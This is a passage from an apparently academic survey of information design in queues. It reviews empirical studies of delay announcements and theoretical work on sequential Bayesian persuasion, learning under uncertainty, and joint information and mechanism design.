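Field studies mostly concern estimated waits or places in line, not "join" and "do not join" messages, but they can test whether people respond to such information roughly as the models assume. Akşin, Ata and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Delay Announcements in Call Centers*, studied a call centre with two priority classes. Callers heard their place in line or how long the longest-waiting caller had been on hold, with updates as they waited. They hung up sooner if they heard larger numbers or if their numbers got worse.

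To interpret this, Akşin and colleagues fitted a model in which callers look ahead and repeatedly decide whether to stay on hold. In their simulations, announcements matter most when the system is congested. The results support the assumption that people keep reconsidering while they wait, and the concern that a position update can drive them away. They count against the assumption that customers are identical, since the model lets callers differ in how much they value service and how much they dislike waiting.

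In the largest experiment, *Delay Information in Virtual Queues* (Yu, Zhang and Zhou, 2022) randomly assigned 1,425,745 rides on a ride-sharing platform to a neutral, optimistic or pessimistic initial wait estimate. The actual waits did not differ between the groups.

| Neutral estimate | Pessimistic estimate | Increase in likelihood of abandoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 6.2% |
| 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 14.1% |
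| 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 19.6% |

A longer estimate discourages riders at first, but the platform then updates it more often, which encourages them to stay. When the estimate changed by one minute, these effects offset each other, so the change had no overall effect. Optimistic estimates had similar effects in the opposite direction.

So riders act on the estimates they receive, and a platform can keep more riders by setting those estimates too low. The experiment therefore measured, on real customers, the temptation described at the start of this section. It cannot show whether riders would keep believing the estimates if the platform routinely set them too low. A trial registered in September 2025, *Are Ride-Sharing Platforms Tempting Riders with Optimistic Time Estimates?*, studies the temptation directly. The benefit of frequent updates is also a problem for recommendation-only policies,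 which give people no sign of progress.

An experiment at an Israeli bank gives better evidence on credibility. Yu, Allon and Bassamboo (2021), in *The Reference Effect of Delay Announcements*, used data from two of the bank's call centres, where callers heard accurate announcements, inaccurate ones or none. They used the times at which callers hung up to infer how long each caller had expected to wait. Accurate announcements changed that expectation, while callers who heard inaccurate ones seem to have relied instead on the average wait they had experienced. This roughly matches the theory's requirement that people learn how reliable announcements are and discount them accordingly.

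### Does waiting become harder to bear?

The assumption that every hour of waiting is equally unpleasant fits the bank's data less well. Once callers had waited about 90 seconds or more, they were loss averse, meaning that waiting longer than they expected bothered them more than waiting less by the same amount pleased them. This was true whether or not they heard announcements.

Webb, Yu and Bretthauer, in *Linking Delay Announcements, Abandonment, and Service Time*, found a similar pattern in other call-centre data. Callers treat the announced wait as a reference point, and each minute past it raises the rate at which they hang up by as much as 52%.

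Loss aversion seriously threatens a policy that leaves customers indifferent. In the running example, a customer who is still waiting after the expected 1.5 hours expects to wait another 1.29 hours. If they now dislike each hour of waiting over a sixth more than before, they will leave. A customer who foresees this won't join. The provider would have to lower the cutoff or randomise more to make joining more attractive.

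Announcements can also make waiting easier to bear. *How Do Delay Announcements Shape Customer Behavior?* (Yu, Allon and Bassamboo, 2017) compares two models using data from a medium-sized call centre. The model in which announcements change both callers' beliefs about the wait and how much they mind each minute explains the data better than the one in which announcements change only beliefs. Callers who heard announcements associated with longer waits behaved as if they minded waiting less, relative to how much they valued the service, perhaps because they felt they had already put so much time into the call. In simulations, callers could be better off hearing one of three congestion levels than receiving more detailed information, which gives some support for coarse messages.

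If what the provider tells callers changes V/C, the theory cannot treat V/C as fixed. The two effects also work in opposite directions, so it is hard to say in general whether a caller becomes more or less likely to hang up over time.

Raw abandonment rates don't show whether customers respond as predicted, because impatient people leave first. If half of all callers hang up at a rate of 20% a minute and the other half at 2%, the average rate among those still holding falls from 11% to under 5% in ten minutes, though nobody has become more patient. A falling abandonment rate is therefore not evidence for the declining residual wait in Che and Tercieux's theorem. Under their optimal policy, nobody would abandon the queue at all, which no call centre achieves.

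When people can see the line, they respond to more than the expected wait. *Waiting Patiently*, a study of an emergency department, found that seeing one more person in the queue raised a patient's chance of leaving as much as waiting another 25 minutes did, and seeing one more arrival had the effect of another five minutes. Some of this may be rational, because doctors see sicker patients first and a new arrival may go ahead of those already waiting. Patients were also sensitive to being overtaken, which is another reason to serve people first-come, first-served where the provider has a choice.

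Aksin, Gencer and Gunes (2019) removed much of this ambiguity with laboratory and online experiments, reported in *How Observed Queue Length and Service Times Drive Queue Behavior*. People gave up sooner in longer queues even when the total waiting time was the same, and stayed longer if the first few services were quicker than expected. Telling them the expected wait weakened the effect of the queue's length.

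## Can the policy be computed, or learned while the queue runs?

A provider that customers trust still has to work out which policy to announce. It can do this by solving a linear programme if there is one server and the rates are known. But the system may be more complicated, and the provider may have only estimates of λ and μ.

### Persuading a stream of receivers

*Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a general model called the Markov persuasion process. A long-lived sender meets a new, short-sighted receiver at each step, and the receiver's action affects the state that the next receiver faces. One example is a ride-sharing platform that advises drivers. Everyone knows roughly how many drivers are in each area (the state), but only the platform knows who is looking for a ride.

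In Wu and colleagues' version, everyone sees the state, and the hidden fact is drawn afresh at each step from a known prior. What the sender discloses today therefore doesn't affect what tomorrow's receiver believes about the new hidden fact. The sender can work backwards by solving a series of linear programmes, as in Sun and Nayyar's method, with each action's payoff including the value of the state it leads to.

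In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) show that an optimal policy can still be computed in polynomial time when the process never ends.

Receivers who plan ahead are much harder to handle. In an example from Gan and colleagues, an agent can guess the result of a coin toss, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The principal, who sees the coin, wants the agent to guess once and then move on to a certain destination. If the agent is short-sighted, the principal can reveal the coin and earn 6. A far-sighted agent who expects the principal to reveal the coin every time keeps coming back to guess again, and the principal earns only 4/3. The principal earns more by giving less accurate advice, such as naming the right side 10% of the time and a random side otherwise.

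The sender's disclosures in one state change how attractive every other state is, so the sender can't solve for each state separately. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP (which few computer scientists believe), no fast method can guarantee the sender any fixed fraction of the best payoff. This holds even when the hidden fact has only two possible values.

They also propose a way round this, in which the sender threatens to stop giving advice for good if the agent ever disobeys. The sender then earns as much as it could from an agent who plans ahead but expects no further advice, and it can compute this policy quickly. In the coin example, the sender does better with the threat than with the vague advice.

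The hardness result concerns rules that depend only on the current state. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) proves that such rules aren't always optimal, because a receiver may need a reward now for having given up a good opportunity earlier, which the current state may not show. The paper's rules summarize the history in one number, the future payoff that the sender has promised the receiver. For processes of fixed length, its algorithm quickly computes an optimal rule of this kind if receivers obey even when they could gain a tiny amount by disobeying.

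A customer who can hang up at any moment is also far-sighted, but Che and Tercieux avoided the general problem by finding an upper bound on how well any policy can do and then a simple policy that reaches it. The hardness result doesn't contradict theirs, since it rules out only a fast method that works for every problem in a broad class.

### What customers know about the past

In a queue, the state itself is hidden, and the sender's policy determines the prior. Iyer, Xu and Zu (2023), in *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs*, study this case with short-sighted receivers. They compare receivers who know nothing about the past, know all of it, or learn it with a lag.

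The paper's example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. The receiver wants to match the state, and the sender always wants action 1. After action 0, the state stays the same with probability 0.8. After action 1, it switches with probability 0.8. The paper's text has a slip here, but its results fit this reading.

If receivers know nothing about the past and always choose 1, the state is 1 half the time. They are then indifferent between the two actions, so the sender gets action 1 every time. A receiver who knows the previous state and action puts probability 0.8 or 0.2 on state 1. They choose 1 without persuasion at 0.8, but at 0.2 the sender can get action 1 only 40% of the time, by pooling the cases where the state is 1 with an equal number where it is not. The 0.8 belief occurs a fifth of the time, so the sender's average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

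Iyer and colleagues prove that the sender never does worse when receivers know less. The obedience constraint then has to hold only on average, as with merged messages in the static model, so the advice can be bad after some histories even if it is good on average.

Knowing the past does no harm if it never moves a receiver's belief outside the range of posteriors the sender wants to produce. For example, the shop wants posteriors of 0 and 0.5, and it can split any prior in that range into those two. Iyer and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of states.

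Both extremes reduce to linear programmes, but a lag makes the problem harder. If receivers in the example learn the past one period late, the sender can average 0.576 with a policy that ignores history, 0.772 with one that uses the last period, and 0.811 with one that uses the last four. Iyer and colleagues leave open whether any policy with finite memory is optimal.

They do show that a policy that ignores history does almost as well as one that uses it when the lag is long. Old information is a weak guide to the current state, so every receiver's prior is close to the steady-state distribution. All receivers will then follow the policy's recommendations if its obedience constraints have a little slack, and the slack needed shrinks exponentially as the lag grows.

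The same approach works in the running example (λ = μ = C = 1, V = 1.5). Suppose customers hear how long the line was some time ago. The worst news is that it was full, and the provider wants even those customers to obey. It can achieve this by saying "join" less often when one person is ahead:

| Age of the news | How often the provider can say "join" when one person is ahead | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
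| Current | Never | 0.50 |
| 1 hour | 48% | 0.60 |
| 2 hours | 79% | 0.64 |
| 4 hours | 97% | 0.66 |
| No news | Always | 0.67 |

If the queue length is reported two hours late, the provider loses less than 4% of its throughput. Customers who keep checking the delayed figures while they wait will also stay. For the first two hours, the time they have already spent in line outweighs any bad news about its earlier length. After two hours, the figures show the queue as it was when they arrived, and the worst they can learn is that they were second. In that case, the chance that they are still second is only 1/3, and they expect to wait another 1.33 hours.

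### When an estimate is slightly wrong

The best policies have no margin for error because they leave customers indifferent between joining and staying away. Suppose the shop thinks the line is short 30% of the time, but customers know it is actually 29%. The shop says "join" on 3/7 of long days, as before. Following this advice is worth 0.29 − 0.71 × 3/7 = −0.014 per day to customers, so an error of one percentage point reduces visits from 60% of days to zero.

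If the shop said "join" on 40% of long days instead of 43%, customers would gain 0.006 per day and come 57% of the time. With perfect knowledge, the shop could get them to come at most 58% of the time.

Wu and colleagues prove that a similar repair works in general. The sender mixes its preferred rule with occasional full disclosure, which gives receivers a strict reason to follow each recommendation. In the shop, full disclosure one day in 15 produces exactly the 40% rule. The sender's loss is at most

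Hε/(p₀D),

where H is the number of steps and ε is the total error in the prior's probabilities. Each action must be better for the receiver than any other by at least D, in cases that together have probability at least p₀. If some action is almost never strictly best, the sender has little room to create slack, and the bound becomes useless.

In a queue, a mistake of this kind has a milder effect. Suppose the provider in the running example underestimates λ by 10% and thinks 0.9 customers arrive per hour. At that rate, a cutoff of 2 would leave customers slightly better off for joining. The provider uses up this slack by also saying "join" 4% of the time when two people are ahead.

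If everyone obeyed at the true rate of 1, lengths 0, 1 and 2 would be equally common. For each customer told to join an empty system, one would join with one person ahead and 0.041 with two ahead. The expected wait would be

(1 + 2 + 0.041 × 3)/2.041 = 1.53 hours.

This is only about two minutes too long, but enough to make customers who know the true rate unwilling to join. Some still join, because the line gets shorter as fewer people obey. In equilibrium, customers follow "join" 90% of the time, which brings the effective arrival rate down to the 0.9 the provider assumed. Throughput is 0.635, compared with 0.667 if the provider had known the rate.

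The mistake affects the decision to join more than the decision to stay. If everyone did join, the remaining wait would fall below 1.5 hours after about eight minutes, and they would then want to stay.

The provider can avoid the problem by dropping the extra 4% and using a plain cutoff of 2, which customers obey at any arrival rate up to 1. If the rate is 0.9, this lowers throughput only from 0.635 to 0.631.

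Errors in the service rate do more damage. If the provider knows λ but thinks the server finishes one customer per hour when it finishes 0.9, a customer told to join under the cutoff of 2 expects to wait 1.70 hours. The line is longer than the provider thinks, and each service takes longer.

### Learning while persuading

A provider can improve its estimates while the queue runs. Researchers measure the loss from having to learn by regret, which is how much less the provider earns in total than if it had known everything from the start.

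The sender in Wu and colleagues' model knows the receivers' payoffs but starts without knowing the prior, how actions move the state, or its own payoffs. After each round, it works out which priors are consistent with the data so far and considers only rules that receivers would obey under every one of them. Among these rules, it favours those that recommend actions it has rarely seen, in case they turn out well.

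With high probability, receivers follow the recommendations throughout, and regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round is therefore about ten times smaller with a hundred times as many rounds.

This guarantee does not carry over directly to a hidden queue, because in Wu and colleagues' model the prior doesn't depend on the sender's policy. The provider can estimate λ by counting arrivals, with a typical error of about 10% after 100 arrivals and 1% after 10,000. But each time it changes its policy, it changes the steady state that customers use as their prior, and the queue takes time to settle.

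Counting also fails if customers have their own beliefs about how busy the line is. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, study a sender who knows the true probabilities but not what the receiver believes. The two interact repeatedly, with a new random state each time.

The sender can discover a customer's belief by testing different rules. Suppose a shop doesn't know what probability a customer assigns to a short line. The shop says "join" on every short day and on half of the long ones, and the customer refuses, so that probability must be below 1/3. The shop next says "join" on every short day and a quarter of the long ones, and the customer comes, so the probability is at least 1/5. Each test halves the remaining range for the customer's odds, so ten tests narrow it about a thousandfold.

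A customer who expects to return might refuse good advice now to make the shop more honest later. Li and Lin's sender discourages this by recording one response and then leaving the rule unchanged for a fixed number of periods. A false response can benefit the receiver only after this delay, and an impatient receiver values delayed benefits little. For example, if each period counts 90% as much as the one before and the delay is 50 periods, lying gains the receiver at most about 5% of the largest possible one-period payoff.

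With this method, regret grows no faster than (log T)², far more slowly than √T. The proof requires the receiver to be less patient than the sender. Against a fully patient receiver, regret grows in proportion to T whatever the sender does.

Li and Lin measure regret against two benchmarks. The static benchmark repeats the best one-period rule, while the dynamic benchmark is the best plan for the whole relationship. In their example, three states have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the receiver earns 1 for matching the state. The sender earns 1 if the receiver takes the first action, 1/2 for the second and nothing for the third. The best one-period rule earns the sender 0.7.

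Over two periods, the sender can average 0.775 if the receiver is patient. In the first period, it recommends the first action regardless of the state, and obeying gives the receiver only 0.2. In the second period, it provides information only if the receiver obeyed, and that information raises the receiver's payoff to 0.8. An uninformed receiver earns 0.5 per period, so obeying and disobeying both give a total of 1.

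The gap shrinks if the receiver is less patient. Over 20 periods with a discount factor of 0.7, the sender averages 0.728. When the discount factor is below about 0.5, the two benchmarks are equal.

Li and Lin's regret bound also holds against the dynamic benchmark, but the sender has to create slack differently. The usual method makes each recommendation more attractive once the receiver hears it, but it can lower the payoff the receiver expects from later periods, which weakens the incentive to obey today. Li and Lin therefore use more full disclosure, which raises that payoff.

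A provider whose customers queue only once can't close most of this gap, because it can't make it up to them on a later visit. A call centre with regular callers could in principle persuade someone to join a long line today by promising better information next time.

### When customers have to report something

So far the sender has learned from what people do. It could also ask them, but they would need a reason to answer truthfully. *Joint Information and Mechanism Design for Queues with Heterogeneous Users* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2021) designs that incentive together with the information customers receive. A provider sells recommendations to two types of customer it can't tell apart. Joining a line of length k is worth v(k) to the low type and twice as much to the high type, where v falls as the line grows and can become negative. Customers report their type, pay a charge that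 depends on the report, and receive a recommendation.

Let q(1) and q(2) be the average v(k) a customer gets by reporting low and high, respectively, counting 0 when the provider turns them away. Up to a constant, the provider maximises revenue by charging q(1) for a low report and 2q(2) − q(1) for a high one.

Suppose q(1) is 0.2, q(2) is 0.5 and the constant is 0. The charges are then 0.2 and 0.8. A high-type customer gets 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2 by reporting truthfully and 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 by pretending to be low. A low-type customer gets 0 by telling the truth and −0.3 by lying. The provider therefore has to leave high-type customers a gain of 0.2 to keep them from lying. Truthful reporting also requires q(2) to be at least q(1), so the provider can't give the low type the more valuable recommendations.

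Customers can also refuse to take part and join without advice at a fixed price, so the constant has to be low enough to make the recommendation worth buying. With this condition, the provider's problem is again a linear programme. In one form of the solution, high-type customers have priority while v(k) is positive and low-type customers have priority once it is negative. In the other, the provider admits nobody beyond a certain queue length and both types below it, except possibly at a few lengths.

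Customers in this model must follow the recommendation once they have paid for it. Since the provider needs their consent only before they hear the recommendation, it can send them into a line they would refuse to join if they could still choose. The policy therefore does not have to satisfy the obedience constraint on arrival, let alone during the wait.
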